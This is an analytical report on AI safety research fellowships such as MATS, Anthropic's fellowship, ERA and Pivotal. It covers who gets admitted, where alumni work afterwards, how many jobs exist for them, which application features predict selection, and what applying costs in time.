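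Between the summer 2024 and summer 2025 cohorts, completed applications rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The number of applicants at bachelor's level stayed at about 520, and nearly all the growth came from people at master's or doctoral level. New graduates therefore faced more competition from people with further research training, though some of those people may still count as beginners.

The fellows may differ from these applicants. MATS doesn't break down its offers by education in these tables, but other programmes describe the people they admit. Pivotal's past fellows range from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades in industry. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* briefly profiles a cohort of 24 across technical safety, technical governance and policy. Four are undergraduates, and at least two have worked for a decade or more, one of them at Google.

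The seven ERA fellows in technical safety all had earlier relevant experience. They include an undergraduate who had done research with Redwood Research, a master's student who had worked on machine learning at Amazon, and an engineer who had helped build a large language model in India. Several may have under two years of paid experience, the usual limit for entry-level, but the biographies rarely give dates. People also choose what to put in a biography, so the biographies are better evidence of what fellows have done than of what ERA requires.

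Fellowships can be open to beginners and still admit few complete beginners. MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience, and Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require it either, but applicants without that experience compete with people who have it. The number of them admitted would be much stronger evidence of access than the eligibility rules, but neither programme seems to publish it.

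Some fellows have already done other fellowships. One of the seven in ERA's technical group has a doctorate and had already completed two other technical safety fellowships, at LASR Labs and MATS. The number of places therefore overstates how many new people are entering the field, and a fellow on a third placement takes a place that could have gone to someone seeking their first.

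## Where fellows work afterwards

Most alumni of the best-known fellowships stay in AI safety, according to the programmes' own counts. But these counts usually include people on research grants, in doctorates or in another fellowship, so they overstate how many have found a permanent job. Anthropic has hired roughly a third of its past fellows, the highest rate of direct hiring any programme has published. There is hardly any reliable evidence on how people who finished other fellowships since 2025 have fared.

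### Offers and hires at Anthropic

A fellowship's conversion rate can be based on all fellows who receive a job offer from the host or only those who accept one. Anthropic has published both figures for different groups of fellows, starting with the share of its first cohort who had joined the company.

| Published | Fellows covered | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | First cohort | Joined full-time | Over 40% |
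| Winter 2025–26 | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer | Over 40% |
| April 2026 | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer | 25–50% |
| July to November 2026 | Past cohorts | Joined full-time to work on AI safety | Over 35% |

In the last column, the middle two rows count offers and the other two count hires, so the figures can't be read as a trend. The range of 25% to 50% comes from an advert Anthropic posted in April, and probably runs from the least to the most successful cohort. If that range covers the same fellows as the final row, at least 70% of those who got an offer accepted it (35 ÷ 50).

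The gap between the two hiring figures, over 40% and over 35%, is weak evidence of a real difference. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, so 40% would be four to six hires, and one person's decision would change the rate by seven to ten percentage points. Recent fellows have also had less time to join the company.

If 35% of the roughly 200 participants to date joined Anthropic, that is 70 people. The true number may be lower, because the 200 may include current fellows, who aren't part of any past cohort. If 50 were still in the programme, 35% of the other 150 would be about 53. Either way, Anthropic has hired roughly ten times as many fellows as it did from the first cohort, though a slightly smaller share of them.

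Anthropic said in a September 2025 job advert that most recent hires on its Alignment Science team had come from the fellowship and similar programmes. Direct applicants to that team are therefore competing with people its researchers have already worked with for months. If the company as a whole has roughly 3,000 technical staff, 70 people would be only about 2% of them.

Not all of these hires were beginners. Anthropic designed the first cohort mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety, though it accepted applications from people at any career stage. It hasn't published hiring rates by experience level, so a new graduate who gets a place can't assume a one-in-three chance of a job.

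### What MATS alumni did in 2024

The older evidence on MATS comes from a survey it ran in early to mid-2024. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the closely related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Fewer had found a job by applying for one. Since MATS, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If they were typical, about 25 of the 72, or just over a third, had accepted a job. Others had gone back to a doctorate or were living on grants. One wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me".

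MATS followed up more closely with a slightly later group, the 36 fellows who continued into a four-month extension in spring 2024. It surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job.

Six of the fellows were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. About three had found work at established organisations, apparently only one of them at a technical safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety.

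In this group, 83% (15 of 18) were working at least partly on AI safety, although few had the kind of job most of them wanted. The group is small, and those who replied may not be typical of the 36. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on there being more interested researchers than positions, and partly on fellows' limited skills or lack of backup plans. Coding agents could do little research in 2024, so they are unlikely to have caused these difficulties.

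### Recent MATS cohorts

When MATS recruited for its winter 2026 cohort, it reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. These alumni looked for work before employers could use AI agents for much research and before the number of fellows grew so much, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to the prospects of someone finishing now.

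Newer figures hint at a lower rate for recent cohorts. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS again said about 80%, this time without the date limit, and counted 446 fellows so far. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which it updated after August 2026, gives 75% of alumni and 631 participants. If both percentages apply to everyone counted, about 357 people were working in the field at the earlier date and 473 at the later one. The 185 newcomers would then account for 116 of them:

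(0.75 × 631 − 0.80 × 446) / (631 − 446) ≈ 63%

This estimate is very rough. It would be 68% if the earlier share was really 78%, and 58% if it was 82%. MATS may also have changed whom it counts, and people who have just finished have had little time to find work. Still, a fall from 80% to 75% is what we would expect if newer fellows were having more trouble finding jobs.

The published results of the most recent alumni survey can't settle where fellows work. MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025 and published a table breaking down 106 of them by cohort. Adding up the cohorts gives 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. Hardly anyone has two employers, so the second figure can't be a count of where people work. It also includes all 18 respondents from the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme, although the extension had barely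 begun. The written summary also differs from the table, giving the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more.

The outcomes of the 2026 cohorts will also not be clear for some time. MATS accepts over 80% of fellows into its extension, which can last a year, so someone who finished the main programme in August 2026 could remain on MATS funding until August 2027. Recent extensions have had 70 to 80 fellows each, according to *Extension Program Manager*, a MATS job advert from May 2026. The advert says fellows have typically secured their next step by the end of the extension, but those steps include independent research funding and "continuing into further research" as well as jobs at labs and safety organisations.

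### Other fellowships

Other programmes publish similarly high figures. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. Its *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This measure is stricter than MATS's because it excludes part-time work. Some fellows took jobs at the organisation they had worked with during the programme, including one at METR and one at Redwood Research.

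LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Many have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research as doctoral students. Pivotal lists employers and universities that its 129 alumni have gone to, as well as Anthropic's fellowship, but doesn't give a comparable percentage. The pilot of OpenAI's Safety Fellowship doesn't end until February 2027, so it has no outcomes yet.

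*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, has the broadest data, drawn from 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay judged this quickly by eye, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition, and calls the result a rough indication. The sample also includes current fellows and people from several policy or journalism programmes, so it doesn't measure who gets technical jobs.

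Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable. Of the 647 fellows, 72 (11%) later did another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, which suggests that ERA's fellows more often need a further step before a job. Even if Clay counted all 72 as working in AI safety only because they were in another fellowship, removing them would lower the 80% figure to about 69%. Repeat fellowships therefore explain only a limited part of the high figure, though grants and doctorates could explain more of it.

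In a comment on the post, Clay estimated that about 30 people in the sample (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That may be a good outcome for someone who wants a technical job, but some donors to these programmes would consider it a failure.

### Why the figures look better than the job market

Alumni with a good job to report are probably more likely to answer a survey, and MATS warns that its 2025 survey favours engaged and successful alumni. For example, if 60 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, and half of them reply but only a quarter of the other 40 do, 30 of the 40 replies will come from people in the field. The survey would then put the share working in AI safety at 75% instead of 60%.

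The 2024 MATS survey leaves even more room for error. About 56 of its 72 respondents were working on alignment, but some 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but response bias could easily be larger than any change between cohorts. LinkedIn data don't depend on survey replies, but they can be biased in a similar way, since people who have left AI safety may not list a short fellowship on their profile.

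"Working on AI safety" can also mean having funding for only the next few months. Pivotal's recruitment notice, *AI Safety Research Fellow*, reports that 70% of fellows who applied for an extension in one recent cohort received funding for up to six more months. They are doing safety research, but they will soon be looking for work again. A useful outcome survey would record whether each person has a permanent job, a temporary job, a grant or a place on a degree, and would be repeated two years later.

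Even an accurate count of permanent jobs wouldn't show how much the fellowship helped. These programmes choose people who already code well and have often done research, and some would have found a safety job anyway. In the 2024 survey, 92% of the alumni who got past the first round of interviews said MATS had helped them, but a fellowship can help someone without being the reason they were hired.

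A better test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. MATS has the records to do this, because it kept a waiting list of 63 candidates in summer 2026. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list had safety jobs two years later, the fellowship would probably have raised a strong candidate's chances by about 20 percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, because mentors ranked the fellows higher. No fellowship seems to have published such a comparison, and Clay was still looking for ideas on how to measure the effect.

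Alumni's answers also suggest that some of the benefit may come at other applicants' expense. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can lead an employer to make a hire it would not otherwise have made, while a reference may only decide which of two good candidates gets an existing job.

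### More fellows than advertised jobs

The number of openings matters more as the number of fellows grows. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs that open each year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists even the field's current headcount among the missing figures.

Adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board are a rough substitute. The board carries about 120 AI safety and security adverts a month, or about 1,440 a year, and 43% of them are for research. Estimates of how many are open to beginners are much less reliable. The table uses both the 6% from the June 2026 snapshot and a more generous 22%, which assumes that employers would accept beginners for a third of the unclassified jobs.

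| Adverts counted | Per year | Fellows per advert |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety and security adverts | about 1,440 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Research adverts | about 620 | 3–4 |
| Research adverts open to beginners, at 22% | about 136 | 15–18 |
| Research adverts open to beginners, at 6% | about 37 | 54–67 |

The last two rows combine a job board with a snapshot of just 69 roles, so they could be wrong by a large factor. The ratios in the last column aren't a fellow's odds of getting a job. One advert can lead to several hires, and Anthropic can hire a fellow without advertising a job. Some fellows return to a degree, some are counted twice because they do two fellowships in a year, and experienced ones can apply for jobs that aren't open to beginners. These factors make the competition less severe than the ratios imply, but fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship and with earlier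 fellows who are still looking.

Anthropic can hire only a small share of the people finishing fellowships. The first cohort was due to finish around September 2025, so 70 hires by November 2026 would be about 60 a year, or roughly 3% of those finishing in 2026.

The high rates at selective programmes are therefore unlikely to hold for fellows in general, at least if only jobs are counted. If 80% of the 2026 fellows went on to work in AI safety, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 new positions in a year, which is more than all the adverts on the board, including senior posts and jobs outside research. Unadvertised jobs could make up some of the difference, but many fellows would have to continue on grants, in doctorates or in further fellowships.

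## What gets newcomers selected, and what applying costs

MATS's analysis of its own admissions is the best evidence on what gets a newcomer into AI safety research. Applicants with research experience or contacts in the field are more likely to be selected, but little in an application predicts how well a fellow will do afterwards. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work. Each application takes hours or days, so applying everywhere doesn't make sense for everyone.

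### What selected applicants have in common

In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track, where most of the offers went, with a formula that appears in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research part of an applicant's score by 0.85 if their experience was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Someone rated 3 on everything would score 3 with directly relevant research experience and 2.4 with distant experience, which is slightly below the average of about 2.5 among applicants at the final stage.

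Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. Four MATS analyses compare how often at least one mentor ranked applicants in different groups: *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* and *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*

| Groups compared | First group | Second group |
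|---|---|---|
| Referee at a safety organisation / no such referee | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Academic referee in AI / no such referee | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Referee from an unrelated industry / no such referee | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Top / bottom fifth on a question about AI risks | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Top / bottom grade on a test of research taste | 47% | 12% |
| Answer about AI risks looks human-written / AI-written | 9.7% | 5.1% |

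Only people at the final stage took the research-taste test, which is partly why its percentages are so much higher. We can't tell from any of these gaps what would happen if an applicant changed one thing. For example, people who let AI write their answers may have weaker applications in other ways, and the detector makes mistakes. Still, MATS forbids AI-written answers unless a task allows them, and may disqualify people who use them.

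The question about AI risks is probably the easiest to prepare for. Applicants put a list of risks in order, and MATS measured how closely their order matched its own. Similarly, *Lateral workshop applications*, a case study of another programme's admissions, reports that the organisers interviewed nearly all the applicants who could state the field's priorities clearly. This rewards background reading, but it could also screen out people who know the field and disagree with it. Listing more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, made almost no difference at MATS, so one more introductory course is unlikely to help much by itself.

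People who had applied to MATS before did better than first-timers. MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages, but the final stage appears to matter at least as much in its table. About 49% of returning applicants reached the final stage of the empirical track, compared with 31% of first-timers. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning group and 14.6% of the others, a proportionally bigger gap. Practice may explain some of this, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again. MATS doesn't count an earlier application against anyone and regularly accepts people who have applied many times.

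### Coding scores and later performance

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. In random pairs of one applicant who met the mentors' standard and one who didn't, the applicant who met it had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Among the people who got in, however, those with higher scores did not tend to get higher ratings from mentors. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Their average, weighted by cohort size, is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

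Coding skill may still help in research. Mentors rated only the people they had admitted, and someone who got in with a weak coding score probably had another strength that made up for it, which can hide the benefit of coding skill. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its writer scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and still won an autumn 2026 place with OpenAI's safety team. The writer thinks a detailed research proposal was the main reason for getting an interview. An applicant in the winter 2026 round got full marks on the older test and received no offer.

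Coding tests still matter for beginners. In MATS's winter 2027 round, the coding task for applicants who reach the empirical track's technical assessment should take three to five hours.

### How little an application reveals

MATS also checked how well the whole application predicted mentors' ratings. According to its summary, the application explained at most about 25% of the variation. But MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts, so two of them exceed that limit.

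But these figures are too high. MATS fitted about nine measures to the ratings of only 67 fellows in one of the two later cohorts and 55 in the other, and with so few people, some measures will match the ratings by chance. A standard statistical correction lowers the 34% to about 24% and the 26% to about 12%. The summary's "at most ~25%" may therefore be about right, even though it contradicts the table.

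The rest of the variation may come from the project, how well mentor and fellow get on, or the ratings themselves. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests mentors were recording one overall impression.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes the one outside check of MATS's own score. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a five-hour engineering test to applicants for a project group they run jointly, and 87 people completed it. MATS's score had almost no correlation with the results (+0.05). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so they differed less than applicants in general, and the score might work better on the full pool.

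Publications seem to be the best predictor of good work, but the evidence is thin. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* calls reviewers' scores for publication record the clearest signal to keep, because they predict both mentors' ratings and later papers. However, reviewers gave those scores in only two of the three cohorts, and the detailed analysis of ratings found no measure that was consistently strong in all three. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the publication score was the strongest predictor of later papers, which is unsurprising because people who have published before tend to publish again wherever they go.

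### Referees and existing connections

Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 had a referee at a safety organisation, and mentors ranked those 250 nearly three times as often as the other applicants. Employers also rely heavily on references. One objection is that relying on references favours people who already know someone in the field.

Ben West, who hires generalists, acknowledged in a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) that asking trusted contacts for referrals means not hiring from outside his circle. Another commenter, Mark Aiken, compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organisations.

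The objection would be weaker if these references picked out better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from winter 2026. Those with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, and the rest averaged 7.31. Fellows with an academic referee in AI averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one. The second gap is larger and runs the other way, but both may be noise.

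Once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, knowing that an applicant had a referee at a safety organisation didn't improve the prediction at all. MATS's analysis still recommends making these referees more visible to the people choosing fellows. On this evidence, that would help well-connected applicants without getting MATS better fellows.

Outsiders still get in. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at a safety organisation. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a MATS fellow, suggests that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they reject, giving specific strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the rejection. A newcomer could then earn a useful reference by applying well, but only if other programmes trusted the letters. Fellowships would also need time to write them.

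### How long an application takes

One applicant in the winter 2026 round recorded spending 22 hours on the MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. The autumn 2026 fellow spent 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 on about 4,500 words of answers for nine research groups, eight of which rejected the fellow. The fellow now recommends applying to three to five groups and thinks 24 hours would have been enough.

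Most applicants spend much less, because MATS rejects them before the longest tasks. The efficient version comes to two hours for the first form, 16 for tests and written answers, and six for interviews. If the same shares of people got through each stage as in summer 2026, the average would be

2 + 0.365 × 16 + 0.236 × 6 ≈ 9 hours

Later applications also take less time. The winter 2026 diarist spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes, reusing answers and a test score, and received three offers, one from a part-time, unpaid programme.

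The timing of application work can matter as much as the number of hours it takes. The MATS fellow who proposed recommendation letters applied to every open fellowship and found that second-round deadlines often fell on the same weekend, usually with about a week's notice. A student on holiday can manage that much more easily than someone with a full-time job or children, so clustered deadlines favour people with free time, who aren't necessarily the best researchers.

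### Ten applications at 5% each

Suppose each application takes 20 hours and has a 5% chance of success. Ten applications would take 200 hours and, if their results were independent, give a 40% chance of at least one offer. But programmes look for similar things, and a reader of Pivotal's post on whether to apply argued that a few applicants have good chances while most have almost none. An invented group with the same 5% average shows how much this could lower the 40% figure.

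| Applicants | Chance per application | At least one offer from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10% | 32% | 98% |
| Other 90% | 2% | 18% |
| Whole group | 5% | 26% |

The 40% has dropped to 26%, which is an average for the group and doesn't match any individual applicant's chances. The strongest applicants could stop after a few applications, while most of the others would put in 200 hours without being selected.

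Applicants don't know which group they are in, but each result gives them some evidence. In this example, someone with five rejections has less than a 2% chance of being in the strongest group, and their sixth application is about half as likely to succeed as the average first application. It would make sense to improve the application before sending more. Real chances aren't fixed, though. The autumn 2026 fellow got into MATS after two other fellowships rejected them, and a different mentor or a better proposal can change the outcome.

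### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal treats an application as a bet. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives this formula:

value of applying = chance of a place × (pay + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of time

Pay includes travel, accommodation and meals. Other benefits are what the applicant thinks the contacts, the mentoring and the good done by the research are worth. The alternative is whatever the person would otherwise earn, and information is what even a rejected applicant learns, which Pivotal sets at £10. Its two fictional applicants give these results:

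| | Undergraduate | Professional, ordinary place | Professional, senior place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Pay | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
| Other benefits | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Alternative | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of time | £80 | £180 | £180 |
| Value of applying | +£180 | −£20 | +£180 |

The undergraduate should apply despite the long odds, because four hours at £20 an hour is only £80 of her time. She would need a 0.6% chance of selection to break even, or 3.8% if the application took 24 hours. Pivotal shortened its form for this reason in April 2026, and the main part now takes most people under an hour.

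The result depends heavily on numbers that applicants must guess. The reader who raised the uneven odds also pointed out that rejections are demoralising and that a job seeker could spend the time on another application. Pivotal replied that people who hate applying can put a higher price on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. At that price, the undergraduate's £180 gain becomes a £540 loss.

Pivotal wants more good applicants, and its advice favours applying. It tells people to apply if the calculator's result is against applying but feels wrong to them, and also if the result is in favour but they feel unsure. The formula can also overstate the good an applicant would do. If a programme fills all its places, accepting one person means rejecting another, so only the difference between their work counts as a gain for AI safety.

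### Fellowships, engineering jobs and independent papers

Applying to fellowships makes the most sense for people who already have some research to show. The autumn 2026 fellow, whose CV listed no machine-learning experience, urges people to apply even if they feel unqualified. But the fellow had a first-author paper on automated planning, two mathematics papers and a software internship at a well-known company. Someone with none of these can still try the two-hour first stage, but has less reason to expect the same result.

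Others advise getting engineering experience elsewhere first, as 80,000 Hours does for complete beginners. This suits people aiming for production safety jobs at labs, which employers told MATS require industry experience. It looks less useful for getting into a research fellowship. Applicants with referees from unrelated industries did worse than average at MATS, though many may have chosen tracks with lower success rates. Junior engineering jobs have also become harder to get.

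Independent research is a third option. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes being rejected by almost every programme, continuing to work on ideas from the application tests, and getting a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. People whose projects failed are less likely to write about them, so one success can't show how often this works. But a project can teach someone to run experiments even if they don't finish it, and if they do, they can include it in their next application.

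### Security, operations and research management

Some newcomers might do better to look beyond research. Nearly half of the AI lab adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board involve information security, and employers say they lack research managers. MATS offers training for some of this work, with a systems security track and, in its winter 2027 call, a track for founders, generalists and people who build up the field. Pivotal was hiring research managers in April 2026.

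A shortage of good managers doesn't mean there are jobs for people who have never managed anyone. After career advisers said her skills were needed, Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, spent about six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and attending events. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no confirmed paid work. One commenter argued that if demand for generalists were so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. Another, with more than 20 years in communications, hadn't seen the supposed shortage either.

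These accounts come from a few people, and those who found work quickly had less reason to join the discussion. The accounts still suggest caution about volunteering for long periods in the hope of a job. Karen Maria Alston, a commenter, worried that the field selects people who can live with months of uncertainty and loses experienced people who have families to support. Aiken suggested short paid contracts, which would let an employer try someone out without asking them to work for free.

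Newcomers often hear that they should write in public. West was sceptical and thought they should instead show that they can already do the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing. A would-be researcher could show a small experiment with working code. An operations specialist might point to a hiring process or an event they have run, and experience from outside AI safety could count.
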